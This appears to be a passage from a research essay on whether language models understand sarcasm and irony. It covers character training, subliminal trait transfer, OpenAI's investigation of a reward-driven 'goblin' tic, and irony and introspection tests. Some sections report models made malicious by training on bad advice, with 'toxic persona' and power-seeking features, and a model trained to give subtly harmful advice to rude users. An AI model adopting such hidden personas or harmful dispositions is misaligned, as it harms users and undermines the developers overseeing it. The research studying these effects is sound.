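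It is also unclear whether the gain came from the personas or from selecting better jokes. Ajayi and Mitra attribute most of it to the data as a whole, but apart from the added stand-up material, every version in the table uses persona jokes and some form of the ranking. Separating the two causes would require training four students. Two would learn from persona jokes and two from jokes that the same teachers wrote without personas. In each pair, one student would get the top ten jokes per prompt and the other a random ten.

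Each persona supplied a sixth of the original jokes, but selection raised the neurotic's share to 24 per cent and cut the wordsmith's to 9 per cent. The wordsmith, which used puns and double meanings, also supplied 31 per cent of the jokes that DPO trained the student to avoid. Success in this study is therefore little evidence of whether the student could construct a new pun.

The stand-up result is hard to reconcile with a robust general ability. After training on fewer than a thousand jokes in another style, the student lost almost all of its improvement. Ajayi and Mitra's explanation is that the comedian wrote for live performance, and the judges may have marked down that style even where the jokes worked.

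### What the student could have copied

In both studies, a teacher model turned the descriptions into thousands of examples before the student was trained. During distillation in *Open Character Training*, GLM used the constitution to produce sarcastic examples. The student was trained only on these examples at that stage, so it could have learned the character from their style.

The comparison with system prompts is more direct evidence about the students, because each student had to follow the constitution without extra training. But a student could do this without a concept of sarcasm, because pretraining text often contains the word "sarcastic" near sarcastic remarks, and the model could associate the word with stock phrases. A stricter test would describe a sense of humour that has no name, such as "praises a disaster for the one part that went to plan". If the model responded to a burnt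 dinner by praising it for being ready on time, stored sarcastic phrases would be a poor explanation.

The published outputs contain familiar phrases. When Maiya and colleagues gave the sarcastic Llama a claim that vaccines mostly make money for doctors, the model called the claim "Another brilliant observation" and offered to put on its "surprised face". Ajayi and Mitra's student models produced similar lines about a climate summit in Brazil. One version wrote that nothing "says" progress like a certain choice of host, and the DPO version wrote that nothing "screams" progress like 200 countries agreeing to fail. The repetition isn't surprising, since the DPO version started from the other one, but it shows that one construction can produce more than one joke.

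Testing the student on material unlike its training data would help to separate the explanations. Ajayi and Mitra did this in part. They trained on headlines and word pairs, but their 400 test prompts also included facts, everyday complaints, abstract concepts and imaginary scenarios. With the Llama judge, the student led the untrained model by 485 points on these mixed prompts and by 467 on a separate set of headlines, so the gain seems to have carried over to new kinds of prompt. However, the researchers pooled the scores across prompt types, and a student can answer a new kind of prompt with a familiar joke format such as "Nothing says X like Y", which works on almost any subject.

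The LessWrong post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* replicated character training and found less transfer. It reproduced the classifier results in chat, but the characters were weaker in emails that the same models wrote as agents carrying out tasks with software tools. This is what we would expect if the models had learned a style of chatting. But a sarcastic assistant that understood the situation might also leave sarcasm out of an email it was writing on someone else's behalf, so emails sent in the assistant's own name would be a clearer test.

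A full control would train several copies of one model on a single topic in one language, for example cooking in English, and test them on other topics and in other languages:

| What the student learns from | What it would mean if irony spread to new topics and languages |
|---|---|
| Ironic answers about cooking | The student learned something wider than cooking phrases |
| Answers with the same tone and stock phrases, all sincere in context | Tone alone is enough to produce apparent irony |
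| Descriptions of an ironic assistant, without any of its remarks | The student connected the description with the behaviour |

The student that learns from sincere answers is the equivalent of the broken puns. It might read "Oh, brilliant" as a response to a dish that really did turn out well. If it became as ironic as the first student on new topics, according to people who read each remark in context, the first student's result would not be evidence of a concept. The share of the effect that spreads is

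spread = (gain on new topics) / (gain on cooking)

For example, if ironic answers rose by 40 percentage points on cooking and by 30 on travel, the spread would be 30/40, or 0.75. The tester would calculate the spread separately for each language, and again after removing answers that contain a phrase from the training data.

The student trained only on descriptions provides the most direct test, because it has no ironic wording to copy. The introspection stage comes close but doesn't qualify, because the student writes its self-descriptions in character and has already learned from GLM's answers.

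Even a positive result would not show what the student had already learned before character training. In a comment on *a list of research directions in character training*, one researcher expected that a deep character would be easier to create from a persona the base model had already learned. A tester could check this for humour by comparing a familiar type, such as a deadpan cynic, with an invented one, such as someone who admires disasters that happen on time. A large advantage for the familiar type would suggest that character training mostly selects from what the base model has already learned.

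### Traits that pass through numbers

One kind of training uses data with no visible style. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that don't display it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

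Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to derive from the same pretrained checkpoint, according to Maiya and colleagues' summary. It therefore can't explain the first stage of their method, which distils GLM into Llama, Qwen or Gemma. The introspection stage meets the requirement because each student learns from its own outputs, and Maiya and colleagues cite subliminal learning as part of their reason for adding it. But Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, the model whose F1 score rose from 0.79 to 0.95 with introspection. The simpler explanation for that rise is that the self-descriptions display the character openly.

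Nief and colleagues also found the effect to be fragile. It depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of training that leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A and B are small matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. Both studies of humour training above also used LoRA. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

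The effect also depended on the system prompt. Without subliminal training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with that prompt and 12.9 per cent when tested with an empty one. These findings come from open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

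Nief and colleagues tested favourite animals, trees and bands, not humour or tone. A favourite animal can be scored by searching for a word, whereas people would have to judge humour, but the procedure could otherwise stay the same. A teacher model instructed to be sarcastic would write numbers, a student from the same checkpoint would be trained on them, and another from a different checkpoint would serve as a control. The test would need several LoRA ranks and the same system prompt in training and testing, because a failure at one setting would mean little.

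If the student became ironic, it couldn't have copied the wording from the numbers it was trained on, but it could have drawn on phrases learned in pretraining. The pun "purrfect", for example, didn't appear among the numbers, but it is one of the most familiar jokes about cats. The tester would therefore have to check whether the student's irony suited new situations, such as Mary's downpour and the farmer's welcome rain.

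## Tracing a playful or sarcastic habit to the training that caused it

In character training, developers know the cause and look for its effects. Often, though, a finished model has a playful or sarcastic habit that nobody intended, and developers want to trace it to the part of training that produced it. Finding that source can help show whether the habit comes from imitated style or an internal concept. If the habit began because training rewarded a particular word, it is weak evidence of a concept. Copied wording is a less likely explanation if the habit came from training text without jokes or sarcasm.

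### OpenAI's search for the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated one such habit, ChatGPT's tendency to compare things to goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

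The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where they clustered. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". If a setting accounts for a share *r* of responses and a share *m* of mentions, then

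concentration = (m / r) ÷ [(1 − m) / (1 − r)]

Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a non-Nerdy one, since (0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly. But the clustering alone doesn't show that training caused the mentions, because a prompt that asks for playfulness might bring out goblins in any model.

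OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 showing the effect. If the reward favoured neither kind of answer and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would show the effect about one time in 75.

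The tendency is probably real, but the reward may have favoured playfulness in general rather than creatures. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful in other ways too, and the developers had designed this reward to favour playful answers. A tester could check by replacing each creature's name with an equally playful word, such as "tyrant" for "goblin", and scoring the answer again. A lower score would mean that the reward favoured creatures, and an unchanged score would mean that it favoured the playfulness that happened to come with them.

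### How the habit reached other answers

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The absolute rise without the prompt could still be small. If the 78-fold gap also held during training, a doubling might mean going from 10 to 20 mentions per 100,000 responses without the prompt, and from 780 to 1,560 with it. A general increase in the word's probability would produce this pattern, because raising a rare word's score by a fixed amount multiplies its probability by about the same factor with or without the prompt.

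OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit worse. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers used some of the model's outputs as example answers in later training, which made the word even more likely. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

GPT-5.5's behaviour gives this account some support. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet its answers mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4's did, even when GPT-5.4 answered without Nerdy. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the company found the cause.

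The evidence from removing the cause is weaker. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the company retired Nerdy in mid-March, but this removed a prompt and left the model's training as it was. If the affected users then received goblins at the ordinary rate, that alone would have cut total mentions by about two thirds. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but its account includes no results from a model trained after those changes. For GPT-5.5 it relied on an instruction in Codex, which can hide a habit without removing it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

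OpenAI was also investigating its own models. Outsiders can't inspect the rewards, count the example answers or repeat the comparison.

### A word, a template or a sense of play

The case fits the style explanation well, because training rewarded playfulness and a few words became markers of it. The phrases that users reported also seem to follow a template. *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (Mother Jones, 2026) includes "sensible little goblin", "filthy little goblins" (about ovens) and "tragic little digital swamp creature". Each has a disparaging or affectionate adjective, the word "little" and a creature.

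OpenAI found that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Most of the tics name creatures known for mischief or mess, and the words have little else in common. Either the reward had favoured each word separately, or training on some had made the others more likely. OpenAI reports its comparison of rewards only for "goblin" and "gremlin", so we can't tell which.

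Even if the habit did spread from goblins to pigeons, that would only show that the model groups creatures by meaning. If a model with a concept of humour is rewarded for playfulness, it should also produce more puns, teasing and understatement, and leave them out where they don't fit. The goblins are good evidence about one habit, but we can't learn from counting creatures whether the rest of the model's humour changed in this way.

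The spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt might seem to suggest something broader than a word, but an outside experiment shows that a bare word can spread in the same way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models on answers that always included "goblin", using one system prompt throughout, then counted goblins under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 training prompts, two models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three other behaviours, including sycophancy, for a total of 120 trained models. Their measure was

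narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread widely. With some other prompts, it stayed largely where the model had learned it. Zhao and colleagues propose that every prompt draws on a shared default character, so training under a prompt close to that default changes the model's behaviour everywhere. To measure closeness, they compared the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt, before training. Habits learned under more distant prompts generally spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

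They also changed the distance directly by first training a model so that its answers under a playful prompt matched its default answers. They then trained it under the playful prompt to mention goblins. The narrowness was 51.3 percentage points, compared with 61.9 without the first step. The habit spread somewhat further but stayed mostly with the playful prompt. This is compatible with what OpenAI found, because a habit can grow at the same rate in two settings and still be far more common in one of them.

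### Whose habits the assistant takes on

A habit can also come from training text in which no assistant appears. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short synthetic stories about people, then tested whether the assistant had taken on the characters' habits. In the experiments most relevant to sarcasm, each training set contained two kinds of adviser. One was helpful and polite. Depending on the training set, the other was sarcastic but still helpful, dismissive and unhelpful, or a saboteur who gave subtly harmful advice. Each kind appeared in 4,000 stories.

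In half of the stories, someone told the adviser not to do something, and the adviser abruptly started talking about an animal. Helpful advisers might talk about bees and sarcastic ones about crows. The researchers call these behaviours tracers. An assistant has no ordinary reason to bring up bees when a user asks it not to edit a draft, so if it does, it probably learned the habit from the helpful characters. A second training set swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

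After training Kimi-K2.6 on the stories, the researchers had another model play a user who asked for everyday advice and then told the assistant not to do something. When the rival character was dismissive, the assistant showed the helpful character's tracer in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. It also showed the helpful character's tracer more often than the sarcastic character's. But when a system prompt told it to speak in a "highly sarcastic, eye rolling style", it showed the sarcastic character's tracer more often. The model had learned both habits and produced the one that matched the character it was playing, so a tester who checks only the default assistant could miss a habit.

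The match might depend on sarcasm itself or on the way sarcastic characters write. A test in the paper's appendix helps to separate these. The rival adviser was now sarcastic, put a numbered list in every reply and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers then wrote system prompts that gave the assistant these features one at a time, in two orders, and forbade the features not yet added:

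| Features in the system prompt | Sarcasm added first | French added first |
|---|---|---|
| One | Sarcasm | French |
| Two | Sarcasm and lists | French and lists |
| Three | Sarcasm, lists and French | French, lists and sarcasm |

In both orders, the sarcastic adviser's tracer was the more common one once the prompt contained two features. A polite assistant that used lists and French, and was told not to be sarcastic, was therefore similar enough to the sarcastic character to take on its habit. Sarcasm may also matter, since sarcasm combined with lists had the same result, but the experiment shows that format can be enough.

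*Story Imprinting* argues that surface patterns can't explain its results as a whole, and it has good evidence for other traits. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed an adviser who gave subtly harmful advice after someone insulted him. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. The test situations were new, and both the insults and the advice varied in wording. The stories showed only human characters, so they gave no direct evidence of what kind of character the assistant was. For this reason, the paper identifies a possible conflict with the persona selection model.

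The evidence for sarcasm is less clear. The researchers acknowledge that their character types may differ in unintended ways, such as tone or role in the story. They avoided this problem for another trait, the university an adviser had attended, by leaving a blank in each story and filling in the name afterwards. They point out that dispositions such as sarcasm can't be swapped in so simply.

Irony does allow something close to it, as with Mary's "Lovely weather". An adviser in a story could say "Well, that went beautifully" about a cake that has either risen or burned. Advisers in the burned-cake stories would get one tracer and those in the risen-cake stories the other. If an assistant told to be ironic then favoured the burned-cake tracer, even when its replies contained none of the stories' phrases, the match would have to involve more than wording. Researchers would also need burned-cake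 stories with sincere advisers, to check that the model hadn't simply linked the tracer to failure.

### Sarcasm features after training on bad advice

Sarcasm has also appeared in models that nobody trained to be sarcastic. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, before and after this training.

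The researchers took the 1,000 features that had become most active, steered the original model with each and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without too much incoherence. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Three others had labels describing sarcasm in advice, reported speech and fiction. The researchers consider another three loosely related to sarcasm: understatement, scathing reviews and descriptions of "what not to do".

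Their explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, is that the characters learned in pretraining include sarcastic people who recommend terrible ideas as a joke. A feature for such a character makes bad advice more probable, so training on bad advice strengthens that feature and also brings out the character's other behaviour. In support of this, obviously bad advice, such as never seeing a doctor, tended to activate two of the sarcasm features, while subtly bad advice tended to activate the understatement feature. The models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

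If the features represent sarcasm, their behaviour is useful evidence for the concept explanation. The words that activated them had no obvious connection with sarcasm, and the features seemed to track a property of long stretches of text, which a feature for a stock phrase would not do. The feature for sarcastic advice also became active after training on several unrelated subjects.

But these labels are again guesses based on the texts that activate each feature most, and those texts combine several things. A long satirical passage of bad advice has a mocking tone, advice that no sensible person would give, and a writer who doesn't mean it. The feature could track any of these. In chat data, the three sarcasm features were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, which mention sarcasm without being sarcastic.

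Wang and colleagues' scoring method adds to the doubt. They counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and chose features that kept incoherence low. This favoured features that made the model seem to endorse harm, which is close to the opposite of irony. The sarcasm-in-fiction feature is the best candidate of the three because it had the strongest effect on satirical answers.

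One could test the labels by using the same bad advice in two contexts. In the first, a quack sincerely tells his patients never to see a doctor, and in the second, a satirist writes the same sentence to mock him. If the labels are correct, a feature for bad advice should be active in both contexts, and a feature for irony only in the second.

Later work confirms that such features become more active but doesn't settle what they represent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same fields. Features labelled as detecting a mocking tone became more active in all four open-weight models studied. The harmful advice was subtle, so the sarcasm can't depend entirely on advice being cartoonishly bad. Three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment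 had already appeared in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, which selected features by a different method.

Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model by hand, though, and gave priority to those whose labels mentioned themes such as sarcasm, manipulation or jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions). Most of the 200 features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers also steered three of the models with features picked at random from the same 200. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. This supports the choice as a whole, but it doesn't show that the sarcasm features were responsible, and most of the features that worked involved the pursuit of power and control.

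Sarcasm might also appear because training has weakened something that normally suppresses it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that became less active in misaligned models. The feature whose activity fell most was associated with the ordinary assistant character, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent. If that character normally suppresses a sarcastic manner learned in pretraining, training on bad advice could bring out the sarcasm without teaching it directly.

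The texts that activate a sarcasm feature most strongly may not be the ones that would make a model sarcastic. In a study of misalignment, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind it, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This difference may also help explain why the stories in *Story Imprinting* had such clear effects, since models had written them and most of the training presented them as an assistant's replies.

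### A checklist for tracing a habit

The first step is to establish that the model has the habit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* as a recurrent expression that is only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. Counting how often a word appears isn't enough, because the word may suit the topic, as "goblin" does in an answer about folklore. They recommend comparing the model's text with writing that has a similar purpose and audience. The tester should also record the date and exact model, because a developer can replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro this way in September 2026, three days after releasing it, to reduce repetition.

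| Question | What to do | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it cluster? | Compare rates across system prompts, subjects and model versions | A playful prompt can bring out the habit without having caused it |
| What rewarded it? | Score pairs of answers that differ only in the habit, and search the example answers for it | The reward may favour something that usually accompanies the habit |
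| Does it spread? | Test prompts, subjects and languages that were not in the training, and look for related words and other kinds of humour | A single trained word can spread to new settings too |
| Does it stop when the cause is removed? | Train two copies from the same checkpoint, one of them without the suspected reward or text | Retiring a prompt or banning a word can hide the habit |

Rare habits require large samples. If a word appears in one answer in 1,000 and removing the suspected cause would halve that rate, the tester needs about 47,000 answers from each copy of the model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

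A third copy would better distinguish the two explanations. Its developers would keep the reward for playfulness but filter out every answer that mentioned a creature. If the copy then called ovens, deadlines and tax forms "chaotic little wizards", training would have replaced one marker with another, as the style explanation predicts. If its answers became playful in varied ways that suited each subject, and people judged that the jokes worked, the reward would probably have drawn on something more general.

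## Testing whether a model knows what is meant and when it is joking

Writing ironically, recognising someone else's irony and reporting one's own are different abilities. A model can write "Lovely weather" for a character standing in the rain without being able to explain what the character meant. There is good evidence that models can write irony and fairly good evidence that they can recognise it. There is little evidence that they can report their own, and the most relevant result so far is negative.

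Tests of recognition bear directly on the concept explanation, which does not require a model to monitor itself.

### One sentence in four situations

A test of recognition should keep the sentence fixed and change the situation, so that the wording gives nothing away. The downpour and sunshine versions of "Lovely weather" do this, and two more situations defeat the crude rule that praise of something unpleasant is always ironic:

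| Situation | Does Mary think the weather is good? | Does she expect Peter to believe that she does? | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and Peter are standing in sunshine | Yes | Yes | Speaking sincerely |
| They are standing in a downpour | No | No | Being ironic |
| Mary is in a downpour, on the phone to Peter, and wants him to visit | No | Yes | Lying |
| It is pouring, but Mary is in a windowless room and has just read a forecast of sunshine | Yes | Yes | Making a mistake |

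In the last three situations, Mary says the same cheerful words and it rains. The mistake differs from the other two in what Mary believes. The irony and the lie differ only in what she expects Peter to believe, so a model needs second-order reasoning to get both right.

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation and give credit for a set only when the model classifies all four situations correctly. A model that always answers "ironic" would get 25 per cent of the items right but no complete sets. Random guessing would get one set in 256 right. Praising the weather in the rain is a standard example of irony that the model has probably read many times, so most sets should use other sentences, such as "What a peaceful street" said beside a building site.

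*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of models with people on short stories that ended in an ironic or a sincere remark. GPT-4 did better than people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. Stories this simple are therefore unlikely to reveal much about current models.

### What collections of tweets measure

Most research on detecting irony has used social media posts, where the wording often reveals whether a post is ironic. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) compares six collections. For one, the organisers of a 2018 competition found 4,792 tweets by searching for hashtags related to irony, and linguistics students then labelled each tweet. A hashtag left in the text would reveal the answer. Even without it, people who tag their own irony may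 make it especially obvious. Another collection consists of exaggerated statements from online arguments, so a model could do well on it by detecting exaggeration.

To see how much the source matters, Yi and colleagues trained three older classifiers on each collection and tested them on all six. These are the averages for RoBERTa, calculated from their results (1 would be a perfect score):

| Training and test texts | Average score |
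|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.74 |
| Different collections, same source and annotators | 0.76 |
| Different sources | 0.52 |

The middle row covers three collections drawn from one body of online arguments. Although they contain different things (sarcasm in general, rhetorical questions and exaggeration), a classifier trained on one did about as well on the others, but much worse on texts from elsewhere. The classifiers may have learned how people argue in one place, or how one group of annotators labels sarcasm. A high score on a single collection is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises irony.

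Yi and colleagues also tested GPT and Gemini models without training them on any ironic examples. Their method prompts the model to write a description of irony, uses that description to build several prompts, and takes a vote among the answers. It beat six other prompting methods and came close to classifiers trained for the task. This is better evidence of a general ability, because the models could not adapt to each collection. But their pretraining data probably included many posts labelled as sarcastic, and the test items still varied in wording.

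### Reasoning about the speaker

A person who misses an ironic remark may understand it after thinking about what the speaker believes. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, built this step into a detector. One prompt has a language model rate how positive the literal words are, and another has it imagine a situation in which someone might say them. A third asks how positively people would normally judge that situation. If *M* is the rating of the words and *E* is the expected judgement, both on a scale from −1 to 1, the basic rule is

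sarcastic if sign(M) ≠ sign(E)

For "Lovely weather" in a downpour, *M* might be 0.8 and *E* might be −0.7, so the rule labels the remark sarcastic. It would also label Mary's lie and her mistake sarcastic, because the words and the rain are the same. The detector therefore also uses a model to rate how likely the speaker is to intend sarcasm. A simple classifier then combines that rating with the size of the gap between *M* and *E* and whether their signs differ.

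Inoshita and Mizuno report that their system outperformed earlier methods on standard sarcasm benchmarks, and that it needed both the mismatch and the reasoning about intention to achieve this. Explicit reasoning about the speaker appears to help, at least in a system designed around it. But the benchmarks supply only the text, so the system has to generate the situation. It might do well by choosing the situation in which people most often say those words, which is the kind of association the style explanation predicts.

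The four situations above would provide a stricter test. The tester would ask the same model to classify each remark under three conditions: immediately, after writing notes on what Mary and Peter believe, and after writing equally long notes on the scene. If only the notes about beliefs improved its answers, the gain would come from reasoning about the speakers and not just from writing more. That result would also suggest that the model has the relevant ability but doesn't always use it.

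### Nonsense with a hidden point

Some ironic remarks have no single literal meaning to reverse. For *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,200 examples of what they call "nonsense with depth" in six languages. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that he has bought all the merchandise. The sentence mocks people who treat political conviction as shopping. To see this, a reader has to know who Guevara was and notice that the purchase contradicts the speaker's admiration.

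In the main test, a model reads such a remark and chooses the best of five explanations. People wrote the correct explanations. GPT-4.5 drafted the wrong ones, which people then checked and edited. A harder version adds the option "none of the above". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with instructions in English for the two larger Qwen models and averaged over three prompts throughout:

| Model | Five explanations | With "none of the above" |
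|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 77.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 83.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 83.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 83.9 | 45.8 |

Random guessing would give 20 per cent on the easier version and about 17 per cent on the harder one, if it has six options. Four of the models scored below that on the harder version, so they weren't guessing at random. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82 to 5 per cent, which one extra option should not have caused if the correct explanation was still available each time. More probably, "none of the above" was usually correct and the models chose a plausible wrong explanation instead. The models that accepted broken puns on PunBreak made a similar mistake, finding a meaning where there was none.

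The harder test therefore measures both understanding and how readily a model rejects every explanation. Qwen3's results support this reading. From the 4B to the 14B version, accuracy rose only from 81.0 to 83.9 per cent on the easier test, but from 6.0 to 45.8 per cent on the harder one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a "deep representational gap" in understanding such remarks, but their tests examine only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the gap is in the representations. They also left out larger models such as GPT-5 because of the cost. Several of the small or older models they tested could usually pick out the hidden point when it was among the answer choices, but were bad at noticing when it was missing.

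In a further test, models had to separate these remarks from other texts. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 81.7 per cent. However, the other texts were mostly quotations, proverbs and posts from one Chinese forum, so models could have told them apart by differences in source, a weakness this test shares with the tweet collections.

### Choosing the funniest card

To monitor its own jokes, a model needs some way to judge whether a line is funny. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements with people's using *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several printed cards. The study used 4,947 rounds from an online version, where one person had chosen from ten cards in each round. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each played every round twice, with the cards in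 a different order each time.

The models chose the same card as the person in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent for random choice. Always choosing the card that other players had picked most often, without reading the sentence it was meant to complete, would have matched the person in 19 per cent of rounds. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds. When a model saw the same cards in a new order, it repeated its earlier choice in about 50 to 63 per cent of rounds, depending on the model.

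Fettach and colleagues traced many of these choices to a card's position in the list and its topic. Every model favoured some positions. DeepSeek, for example, often chose the third card, and Grok the last. Most of the models also favoured certain topics. People chose cards about bodily functions in 21 per cent of rounds, while every model except GPT chose them in 31 to 40 per cent. All five models chose cards about politics and identity less often than people did, possibly because of safety training.

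The researchers tried to predict each model's choice from the position and topic of the cards alone, again without the sentence. The predictions were correct in 36 per cent of rounds for Grok, 35 for DeepSeek, 34 for Gemini, 24 for Claude and 17 for GPT. Much of what looks like a shared sense of humour could therefore be a shared taste in topics and a habit of choosing certain positions. The predictions still failed in most rounds, so something else also affected the choices.

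The low agreement with people is harder to interpret because each round records one person's choice, and two people might also agree in only a fifth of rounds. A better comparison would have several people play each round and measure how often they agree with one another.

Researchers could also keep the ten cards in the same order and change the sentence they have to complete. A model that responds to the joke should often change its choice, because a card that is funny in one sentence may be pointless in another. A model with a bias towards cards about bodily functions would tend to choose the same one. Passing this test would show only that a model can judge lines on a list. The model might still be unable to tell whether it meant its own last remark as a joke.

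### What would count as monitoring

Asking a model "Were you joking?" after it has made a sarcastic remark doesn't settle the matter. The model can reread its reply, recognise the sarcasm as it would in anyone's writing, and answer correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective, which apply to irony as follows:

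| Condition | What it requires of "I was being ironic" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The remark really was ironic |
| Grounding | Changing the internal state behind the remark would change the report |
| Internality | The model did not infer the answer from its own text |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registered that it was being ironic, and did not merely let the irony spill into its answer |

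Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model whose activations have been pushed towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the push has made that word more likely. The answer is correct, but the model may not have registered anything about its own state before writing it.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

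In research first published in 2025, Lindsey of Anthropic tested these conditions by injecting concepts into Claude models. For a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations, as in steering, while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own answer.

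At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one selected example, the closest of his to a tone of voice, Lindsey injected the difference between text in capitals and ordinary text, and the model reported something like loudness or shouting.

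Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts and 100 trials each. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected unless it had first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

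| Model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (must also name the concept) | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant | 38.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained only | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 32B, without the document | 0.3% | Not compared here |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 percentage points higher than without it |

The pretrained Gemma shows why false alarms matter. It reported injections about as often as the assistant did, but it did so just as often when nothing had been injected. In a similar comparison of OLMo checkpoints, a model could tell whether anything had been injected only after preference training.

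The Qwen model could also partly identify which concept the researchers had injected. Perfect identification among the nine possible concepts would give 3.17 bits of information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it.

### Irony went unnoticed

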